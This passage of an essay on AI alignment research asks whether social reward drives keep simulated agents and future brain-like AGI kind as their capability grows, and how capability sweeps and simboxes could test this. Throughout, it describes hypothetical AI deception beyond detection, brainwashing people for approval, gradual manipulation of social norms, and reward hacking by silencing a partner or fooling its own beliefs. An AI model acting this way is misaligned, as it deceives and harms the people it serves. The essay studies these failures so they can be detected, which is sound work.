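The pessimist argues that Byrnes is honest because, when he is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. He imagines this only because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligent AI could find lies that it had no plausible chance of being caught telling, and then nothing would hold it back. If it wanted admiration, it could also brainwash people into admiring it. On this view, Approval Reward produces cooperation among people of roughly equal power but will not make a superintelligence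 kind to humans. The pessimist adds that people do start to behave badly or erratically when they have unchecked power over others or no social contact.

The optimist replies that Approval Reward also produces pride, which doesn't need a real observer. Some people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, without trying to brainwash the character into approving of them. Byrnes also worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind much, yet is hardly bothered by disagreeing in public with someone who will think less of him for it. If he feared only disapproval, he should react the opposite way. The optimist thinks Byrnes takes pride in being honest and correct, and fears failing by that standard. On unchecked power, the optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane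 and humble.

Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind would survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they arise in the right way. Because seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, he has less hope for virtues learned from other people's approval than for pride that grows from something the agent already wants. For example, an agent that innately dislikes confusion might come to admire people who seek the truth and then take pride in being like them.

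An agent that holds back only to avoid punishment can behave just like one that also holds back out of pride, until the power gap becomes large. In Hughes and colleagues' Harvest game, one agent can fine another 50 points. If taking an extra apple earns 1 point and risks that fine, it is worthwhile only when the chance of a fine is below 2%. As an agent gets better at evading its partner, that chance might fall from 16% to 8% and then 4% without changing its behaviour, but at 1% it would start taking the apples. An agent that also loses 2 points of pride for each extra apple would never take them, so the two agents behave differently only once the chance falls below 2%.

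An experimenter can test whether good behaviour depends on punishment by removing the partner's ability to fine a weak agent, without waiting for an agent capable enough to escape punishment. The weak agent needs enough further training to learn that the fines have stopped, since one that fears punishment may behave well for a while out of habit. A test of pride would also require agents with something like Approval Reward, which none of the experiments with simulated agents have had.

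Sympathy could weaken for a related reason. Byrnes thinks its strength depends on how important and high-stakes the other person seems. A partner who can no longer help or harm the agent may seem less important. If so, the agent's reward for relieving the partner's distress would shrink as the power gap grew.

The pessimist also fears a gradual change. An AI driven by sympathy might want everyone to feel blissful but hold back because it respects social norms. It could then slowly shift the norms until people accepted that kind of life. The optimist answers that an AI proud of its respect for people would notice this pattern and object. The optimist adds that very weak sympathy does nothing and very strong sympathy overwhelms everything else, so some range in between should work. Byrnes doesn't know where that range lies, and the strength that works in a small agent may not work in a more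 capable one.

### The measure creates the jump

A sudden change can also come from how an experimenter scores behaviour. The main dispute about this concerns language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters.

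Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the choice of measure produced most of these jumps. An answer with several digits counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability $q$, independently, it gets an answer of $L$ digits right with probability $q^L$, which stays near zero for a long time and then rises steeply. The same arithmetic applies to a rescue that requires ten correct actions in a row:

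| Chance that each action is correct | Completed rescues | Correct actions out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 7.0 |
| 80% | 11% | 8.0 |
| 90% | 35% | 9.0 |
| 95% | 60% | 9.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 9.9 |

A pass mark has a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if skill grows steadily with the logarithm of a model's size, the score on a test that records only whether skill exceeds a threshold will jump from 0 to 1.

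To test their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same GPT-3 answers by how many symbols were wrong, and the jumps in arithmetic became smooth improvements. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, two all-or-nothing measures accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps in image-processing networks by counting how many images had errors below a cut-off. They do not claim that language models can never have emergent abilities.

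Wei, Tay and colleagues had already considered this explanation and found it incomplete, because jumps also occur in classification tasks, where answers do not have many parts. Later work found jumps that remain when the measure is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models gave to the correct answer on two multiple-choice exams. This probability is continuous, but it began to rise only when the models' general prediction error fell below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other tasks, including modular arithmetic, that still show jumps under smoother measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures jumped together, and interprets this as evidence of a real reorganisation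 inside the model.

The measure therefore explains many jumps but not all of them. Even a jump it explains can have real consequences. A partner may starve if the agent gets only nine of the ten actions right, so the rate of completed rescues is still what matters to the partner. The smoother measure helps predict when that rate will rise or fall.

### Runs that split by seed

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that challenges both sides. They trained small language models to add numbers, using 200 seeds at each size, and tested them on longer numbers than any in training. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, those that mostly failed and those that mostly succeeded. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model per size would see a sudden jump whenever one model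 came from the lower cluster and the next from the higher one. The clusters remained with a continuous measure of error.

Clusters also appeared in Qwen2.5, a family of larger language models. Researchers reset the final layers of a model with 0.5 billion parameters and retrained it 80 times, each with a different random seed, on text that included some multiple-choice questions. Some copies relearned how to answer in the right format, while others scored near zero. When the researchers used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and the same mixture of text, all 80 copies relearned the format.

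Another of their experiments is a closer analogy for social behaviour. Models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules, the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler one based on word order. Test sentences showed which rule each model had learned. Most models with three layers scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. Models with six layers were more consistent. Most seeds scored 100%, but some were consistently wrong and scored 0%.

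A reward for ending a partner's cries is ambiguous, because an agent can earn it by feeding the partner or by silencing it. Small agents might do some of each, while larger agents each commit to one. The average helping rate could then rise with size even as a few agents stopped helping altogether.

### Smoother measures and spread as warnings

The best smooth measure for the barrier example is the difference in cost between the barrier and feeding. This margin is 3 points at every planning depth from 13 to 20 steps. It then falls to 2, 1 and 0 at depths 21, 22 and 23, and becomes negative at 24. An experimenter who stopped at 20 would see no trend in either the margin or the helping rate. Wei, Tay and colleagues had a similar problem with language models. Their smoother measure improved even in small models but did not let them predict the model size at which a jump would occur.

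Growing spread between seeds can give an earlier warning. Zhao and colleagues saw the results split into two clusters well before most seeds succeeded. If the same happened with an exploit, a few agents would find it at a scale where nearly all the others still helped. An experimenter needs many seeds to see this. If 2% of agents find the exploit, the chance of seeing at least one of them is 18% with ten seeds, 80% with 80 and 98% with 200. The experimenter should also look at the whole distribution of results. Zhao and colleagues used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the closest distribution with a single peak.

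The split itself can appear without warning. In the addition task, no single-layer model succeeded on the longer numbers, however wide it was, and highly successful models first appeared at three layers. Running more seeds below that minimum would not have helped predict the break. More seeds also wouldn't help in the barrier example if every agent calculated its costs exactly, because all of them would switch at the same depth. More spread doesn't always mean that a break is coming, since badly tuned training can also make results vary.

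### Scripted exploits and exact solutions

Of all the warnings, a scripted exploit shows most directly where a break will be, and it can do so before any agent finds the exploit. In the barrier example, a program that builds the barrier loses 15 points in total, and one that always feeds the partner loses 12 per bout. Building the barrier therefore loses fewer points overall from the second bout onwards, so the experimenter can expect a break in any agent that plans or learns over more than one bout.

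If the reward depends on the agent's belief about its partner, the agent may exploit the reward by changing that belief. The experimenter can test for this by overwriting the agent's estimate of its partner's distress with "well fed" and measuring how much the reward rises. A large rise means the agent has a strong incentive to deceive itself.

Nobody appears to have tested how often scripts predict the exploits that agents later find. Some predictions would be false alarms, because an agent with foresight might refuse to build a barrier that would increase its reward, much as Byrnes avoids cigarettes.

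Solving a simple world exactly reduces the guesswork in predicting breaks. The simplest food-sharing world has about 100 situations that matter, since each animal has either high energy or a count of how long its energy has been low. Adding a barrier that is either built or not would double that number. A computer can find the best policy in such a world for every planning depth and discount factor, and so locate every point at which that policy changes. Leonardos and Piliouras similarly mapped where equilibria merge and vanish as exploration changes in two-player, two-action games.

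An exact solution shows which policy is best, but learning agents may not find it. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's grid version of the Stag Hunt, making one player prosocial helped little, although they had proved that it helps in the simple game. The stag runs towards the nearest player, who usually meets it alone, gets hurt and learns to stay away. An exact solution also covers only what the designer put into the world. The original food-sharing world has no barriers, so solving it would not show that building one could benefit an agent.

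### Exploits that nobody imagined

Nobody foresaw box riding in hide-and-seek, so nobody would have scripted it, included it in a simplified world or designed a smoother measure of it. Comparing training runs with different random seeds could have revealed it, but only after an agent had learned it.

An experimenter can instead train agents to look for exploits. Such an agent would earn the usual social reward but take a large penalty whenever its partner was well fed, so it would do best by collecting the reward while the partner starved. It might find the barrier, or a fault in the simulator that no human had noticed. Agents that start with general knowledge, like those in *AgentGarten*, may be especially useful because they need less trial and error. The searching agent should be more capable than the agents in the sweep, so that it finds exploits before they do. But even if it finds nothing,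 a more capable agent might, so the search can't rule out an exploit that only the final, untested AGI could discover.

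## Would a trend found in today's agents hold for brain-like AGI?

Suppose a sweep goes as well as anyone could hope. Helping rises steadily with capability, the fitted curve predicts the held-out agents correctly, and a determined search turns up no exploits. The experimenter still has results only from fairly small networks in a simulated world, and wants to predict the behaviour of an AGI that nobody has invented. That step depends on four premises:

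1. The social-reward specification means the same thing in both systems.
2. Brain-like AGI differs from the tested agents mainly in network size, planning depth and training length.
3. The two learning algorithms respond to those changes in similar ways.
4. No trend break lies between the largest tested agent and the AGI.

The prediction depends on all four premises being true. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 41%. Box riding and the soundproof barrier already give reason to doubt the premise that a trend will continue unbroken, and the other premises have difficulties too.

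### The same reward in a different mind

*LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Jacob Cannell, 2022) makes the most hopeful argument that a reward keeps its meaning as an agent becomes more capable. Cannell, who blogs about AI and neuroscience, thinks brains attach innate drives to learned concepts by *correlation-guided proxy matching*. An innate circuit computes a crude version of a concept and, at a critical stage of development, connects to the learned neurons whose activity rises and falls with its own. After that, every improvement in the learned concept also improves the drive. If brain-like AGI worked this way, one small circuit could connect to the concept "someone else is suffering" in a network of any size, and the reward would track suffering better as the agent became more capable.

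The match can also go wrong, as it does for the goslings that follow a boot. This can't happen in the food-sharing world, because the code specifies which agent is the Partner, but an AGI would have to work out what to treat as a partner. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes worries that an AGI could be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or could care so much about teddy bears that it spends resources on their "welfare". A sweep with a single partner can't reveal either error. An experimenter could add a doll that makes hungry faces but needs no food, and an animal that needs food but has no face, and record which of them the agent feeds as its network grows.

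A sweep may also test only a small part of the reward. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Byrnes guesses that human social instincts consist of something like 30 innate reactions, while Cannell may expect about five. A sweep that tests one reaction wouldn't show how 30 work together. Byrnes finds it tricky to think through the effects of Sympathy Reward, harder for Approval Reward, and harder still for the two combined.

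The largest difference may be that people can get a reward just by thinking. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of an important person who said something confusing an hour ago. You now realise it was a compliment and feel the reward, although nothing new has happened in the world. Byrnes also suggests that a person may imagine how they look to others 10,000 times a day, and that each time brings a much weaker version of the reward for real approval.

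This would change the effect of planning depth. Suppose, for illustration, that real praise is worth 1 point and imagined praise 0.02. An agent that has ten thoughts per action can earn at most 0.2 points between actions by imagining praise, but one that has 100 can earn up to 2, more than the real praise is worth. The deeper thinker might daydream instead of helping, or it might help when nobody is watching, because it can always imagine an audience. Agents that earn reward only from events in the world would show neither effect, and most published results on social rewards come from such agents. Programmers could build agents that earn reward from their own thoughts, since the "curiosity" rewards that some researchers use already depend on more than visible behaviour.

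### A different life

Network size is one way an AGI could differ from a small agent. Cannell describes the human brain as a linearly scaled-up primate brain and argues that new abilities emerge when a simple, general architecture grows. If he is right, a sweep of network size and training covers most of the difference between a weak mind and a strong one.

Byrnes puts more weight on life experience. He thinks an AGI needs both the right innate drives and a suitable upbringing to end up with good values. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes, and some of those animals later attacked someone, so a good upbringing can't replace the right drives. But feral children and the children of Romania's orphanages show how badly people with human drives can turn out without a normal childhood. Even among people with ordinary upbringings, views on slavery have differed greatly between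 cultures.

Training length captures little of this because it measures only the number of steps, not what happens in them. Cannell expects the difference to be small, since an AGI will learn human languages and absorb human culture. Byrnes doubts that an AGI will have anything like a human childhood, and adds that human drives have only developed at human speed.

An experimenter could also vary the agents' upbringing as another axis of the sweep. Some agents would grow up with partners that return favours, some with partners that ignore them and some with partners that punish them, and all would then meet the same new partner. Three upbringings would triple the example grid from 1,920 runs to 5,760. If helping rose with capability after every upbringing, the objection that an AGI would have an unusual childhood would be weaker, but it would remain, because no childhood in a grid world resembles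 reading every book ever written.

### How close are the algorithms?

Current agents differ in how much they resemble the actor-critic, model-based learner that Byrnes describes.

| System | World model | Separate policy | Value function | Looks ahead before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | No | No | Yes | No |
| A2C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dreamer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
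| Brain-like AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

DQN and A2C are *model-free*, meaning they learn what to do without learning to predict what will happen. Dreamer and MuZero are *model-based*. MuZero matches Byrnes's outline in every column, but the outline leaves out most of the algorithm.

Dreamer looks ahead during training. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes its third version, which has separate networks for the world model, the critic and the actor. The world model learns from real experience, while the actor practises on imagined sequences of 16 steps. When Dreamer acts, it just follows the actor. With a discount factor of 0.997, about 95% of the value of a steady stream of reward lies beyond those 16 steps, so Dreamer's foresight depends heavily on the critic.

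Dreamer's world model also predicts the reward, so a Dreamer agent in the food-sharing world would learn from predicted social rewards. If its world model were too small to keep track of the Partner's hunger, it would predict no more reward for feeding a starving Partner than for feeding a full one. Enlarging the world model could fix this and increase useful helping. Enlarging DQN's network would not have this effect, because DQN learns from rewards it actually received.

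On Byrnes's account, imagining a compliment triggers a real reward and continues to do so. Dreamer's predicted rewards work differently. Training keeps correcting them to match the real score, so the agent would learn that an imaginary compliment earns nothing.

There is some evidence that scale affects both types of algorithm similarly. Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer on more than 150 tasks with the same settings, and report that larger models score higher and need less experience to solve a task. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) cites a similar result for BBF, a model-free agent. Making BBF's network deeper and wider helped it learn from limited experience more than complex changes to its algorithm did.

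But larger models aren't always better, even within Dreamer. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding World Models with Non-Curated Data* (2025) compares two sizes of the same Dreamer version. The larger was better at making a simulated walker run but worse at making a four-legged robot walk. If size can help one algorithm on one movement task and hurt it on another, it could easily have opposite effects on two algorithms in a social task. All these results are also scores on ordinary tasks, so they show how skill scales but not how helping would.

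Size is no longer much of an obstacle. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, which has 2 billion parameters and learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone. Recordings would complicate a social sweep, though, because if they showed people helping one another, an agent could learn the habit from them, and even the zero-weight control might look kind.

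### From language models to agents, and from agents to AGI

In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that language models' abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human text, which is also why they can follow instructions in a common-sense way. A reinforcement learning agent, by contrast, has to discover for itself what earns reward. Byrnes calls the two "profoundly different algorithm classes" and says that nobody can extrapolate from one to the other. If he is right, we can learn almost nothing about brain-like AGI from the cooperation rates of language models in social dilemmas, whether those rates rise or fall with model size.

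Byrnes does not apply the warning to agents like MuZero. He places them in the same broad class as brain-like AGI, and relies on that when he uses MuZero to show that a learner needs a reward from somewhere. That argument holds for any learner in the class, whatever the rest of its code, but how steeply helping rises with network size depends on much finer details, including how the network represents other agents and how it explores. Membership in the class is therefore good evidence that the zero-reward result would carry over to brain-like AGI, but weak evidence that the slope would.

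The classes may also be less distinct than the warning suggests. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes extends his argument about scheming to any future language models that get most of their competence from reinforcement learning. Such models could be better evidence about brain-like AGI than today's models are.

Byrnes and Cannell disagree about how much of the final algorithm researchers already have. In his 2022 reply to Cannell, Byrnes leans towards the view that only one natural approach to the learning algorithm is practical, as opposed to the view that there is a vast range of possible AGI algorithms. For example, researchers seem to have invented temporal difference learning before finding that the brain uses something like it. However, they took the idea of adjustable connections from neuroscience, so that resemblance is not evidence of convergence. If there is only one practical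 approach, better algorithms should gradually become more brain-like, and experimenters could repeat a sweep with each generation to see whether the trend becomes stable.

Cannell thinks the convergence is already well advanced. He points out that networks trained to predict images or words develop internal features that match activity in parts of the cortex, and that the match generally improves as the networks grow. Byrnes expects larger differences to remain and suspects the missing ideas are big. Even Cannell doubts that transformers, the networks behind current language models, will reach AGI in their present form, because they make too little use of *recurrence*, in which a network feeds its own activity back into itself. Neither thinks an experimenter could run a sweep on the final algorithm today.

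### People of different ability

Humans are the only case in which real human social instincts operate at different levels of ability. Byrnes gives two examples of brilliant people with very different characters, which are too few to establish a trend or rule one out. The mathematician Emmy Noether was, as far as he can tell, a good person all round. He has only contempt for William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later promoted eugenics.

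For *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) gave university students an intelligence test, divided them into higher- and lower-scoring groups without explaining why, and had each group play a repeated prisoner's dilemma two days later. Players got 48 each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator 12. After each round, there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner.

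The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups began with similar rates of cooperation. By the end, the rate was 80 to 90% in the higher-scoring groups and about 40% in the lower-scoring ones. When the chance of another round was only 50%, cooperation was low in both and most of the difference disappeared, except in one unusual session.

A purely selfish player would also respond to the chance of another round. Suppose each partner either always defects or cooperates until the other player defects. If a share $q$ of partners cooperate in this conditional way, then at a 75% chance of continuing, doing the same earns more per round than constant defection when

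$$48q + 21.75(1-q) > 31.25q + 25(1-q)$$

which requires $q$ to be above 16%. At a 50% chance, the required share is 38%. Cooperation is therefore a safer bet for a selfish player when the game is likely to last.

Other results suggest that the more able players were better at pursuing their own interests. In the final games at the 75% chance, members of the lower-scoring groups defected constantly about 44% of the time, even though conditional cooperation earned them 28% more. They were also more likely than the higher-scoring groups to defect just after both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points but risked the partner's future cooperation. In a repeated Stag Hunt, where abandoning a successful hunt brings no immediate gain, the groups did equally well. The groups also gave similar answers when Proto and colleagues asked whether they cooperated because it was right or because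 it felt nice.

Groups higher in agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but the gap shrank with experience. This trait, which is close to a social drive, thus affected initial cooperation, while intelligence affected the final rates. An experimenter who saw only the final rates might conclude that more intelligent people care more about others. A sweep can test that interpretation with a control that sets the social drive's weight to zero, which is impossible in an experiment on students.

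Knowing about a difference in ability can also affect cooperation. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that revealing players' intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players had less trust in less intelligent partners. An AGI that knew it was far more intelligent than the people around it might also trust them less and cooperate less, in addition to any effect of its greater power.

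The range of ability in these experiments is tiny compared with the range that matters. Proto and colleagues' 792 participants were all students, who generally played for 45 minutes and earned about £20 each. The most and least able had brains of the same design, with neuron counts within a factor of ten. They were also roughly equal in power, and could gain only 2 points by betraying a cooperative partner. People may also differ in the strength of their drives, and Byrnes plans to study whether such differences explain personality. For now, they make it harder to attribute any difference in kindness to intelligence alone.

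### Raising agents in simulated worlds

Cannell's 2022 proposal would extend the test well beyond the human range. He suggests raising agents in *simboxes*, simulated worlds cut off from the outside, and scoring each design on ability and altruism while making it more capable. He hopes many such runs would lead to "alignment scaling theories" that predict how a design will behave after release. This is close to a capability sweep, although Cannell would also compare different designs and motives.

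The simplest simbox would be a text adventure run by a language model. Later ones would resemble Minecraft, and eventually human-level agents would grow up in fantasy worlds with magic instead of technology. Panels of people would judge how closely each agent's actions matched what the other agents would want, and simpler AI systems would learn to predict the panels' ratings. The agents would never see the scores, so they couldn't learn to please the judges. In one final test, an agent that had won great power would choose between ruling forever without the others and giving up its life to revive and empower them.

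Cannell's agents would start out selfish, driven to gain knowledge and options, and become altruistic as they learned what others want. He therefore expects their scores to fluctuate, especially early on. A trend fitted only to young agents could point the wrong way. He also warns that an agent that expects a god to judge it has a selfish reason to behave well, so designers would have to avoid worlds in which such beliefs take hold.

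Byrnes calls simbox testing "an excellent idea" and wants people to start building the software for it now. But he sees it as an extra layer of protection on top of other reasons for expecting an AGI to be safe. He distinguishes between using simulations to check a theory of why an agent should be kind and using them to tinker until an agent seems kind. Tinkering is risky because the simulation will differ from reality, and the same training could produce a kind agent in the simulation and a dangerous one in reality.

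Cannell's safety measures create one such difference. His agents would have no concept of computation, so they couldn't suspect that they were in a simulation, whereas a useful AGI would know about computers. Cannell answers that people born in 2000 are about as well aligned as people born 2,000 years earlier, despite everything humanity has learned since. The comparison is not very reassuring, because views on slavery changed enormously between those eras even though people in both had the same kind of bodies and lived among others of similar ability.

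Using simulated partners may be a more immediate problem. In a comment on *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes accepts that only data can show how strong each drive should be, but warns that an AI could learn compassion for other AIs and remain indifferent to humans. A sweep with simulated partners could produce such an AI and still show a high helping rate. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes lists a test protocol for each assumption among the things a workable plan still needs.

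A sweep would be more useful to Byrnes if it tested a specific explanation. Suppose a theory predicts that larger networks represent self and other more distinctly, that this weakens the sympathy signal, and that helping then falls. An experimenter could measure all three in agents of each size. If they changed as predicted, and restoring the signal restored the helping, developers would know what to look for inside an AGI and would not have to rely only on the trend in helping.

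### Does the direction survive a change of algorithm?

Experimenters can already test part of the third premise. They could train DQN, A2C, Dreamer and MuZero agents in the same world with the same payoff-based social reward, and measure whether helping rises or falls with capability in each. With five network sizes, 20 seeds and zero-weight controls, this would take 800 runs. If the direction of the trend differs between DQN and Dreamer, there is little reason to expect it to hold for brain-like AGI, whose algorithm has not been written yet.

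All four algorithms must be able to learn the task, which DQN and A2C failed to do in aintelope's changing grid worlds. The experimenter should tune each algorithm separately and plot helping against competence rather than parameter count. Dreamer and MuZero use part of their networks for a world model, so equal parameter counts would not mean equal ability. The experimenter should compare the direction of the difference between the social agents and their controls across algorithms. Its exact slope will probably vary, much as He and colleagues' exponents did while their ranking stayed the same.

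Agreement among the four algorithms would be encouraging but far from conclusive. If each algorithm's trend were equally likely to go in either direction, all four would agree by chance one time in eight. Repeating the comparison in several worlds would make chance agreement much less likely. The direction might well differ between worlds, as it did between Gathering and Wolfpack, but the algorithms should still agree within each one. The four could also share a trend that the brain's algorithm lacks, because they all train neural networks by small adjustments to their connections.

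Disagreement between agents could be informative too. If helping rose in Dreamer and MuZero but fell in DQN and A2C, the world model would be the likely cause, and the two model-based agents would be the better guide to brain-like AGI. The experimenter could test this by limiting how much Dreamer learns from imagination and seeing whether the trend weakens. If Dreamer and MuZero disagreed with each other, the experimenter would have no good basis for predicting even the direction of the trend in an AGI.
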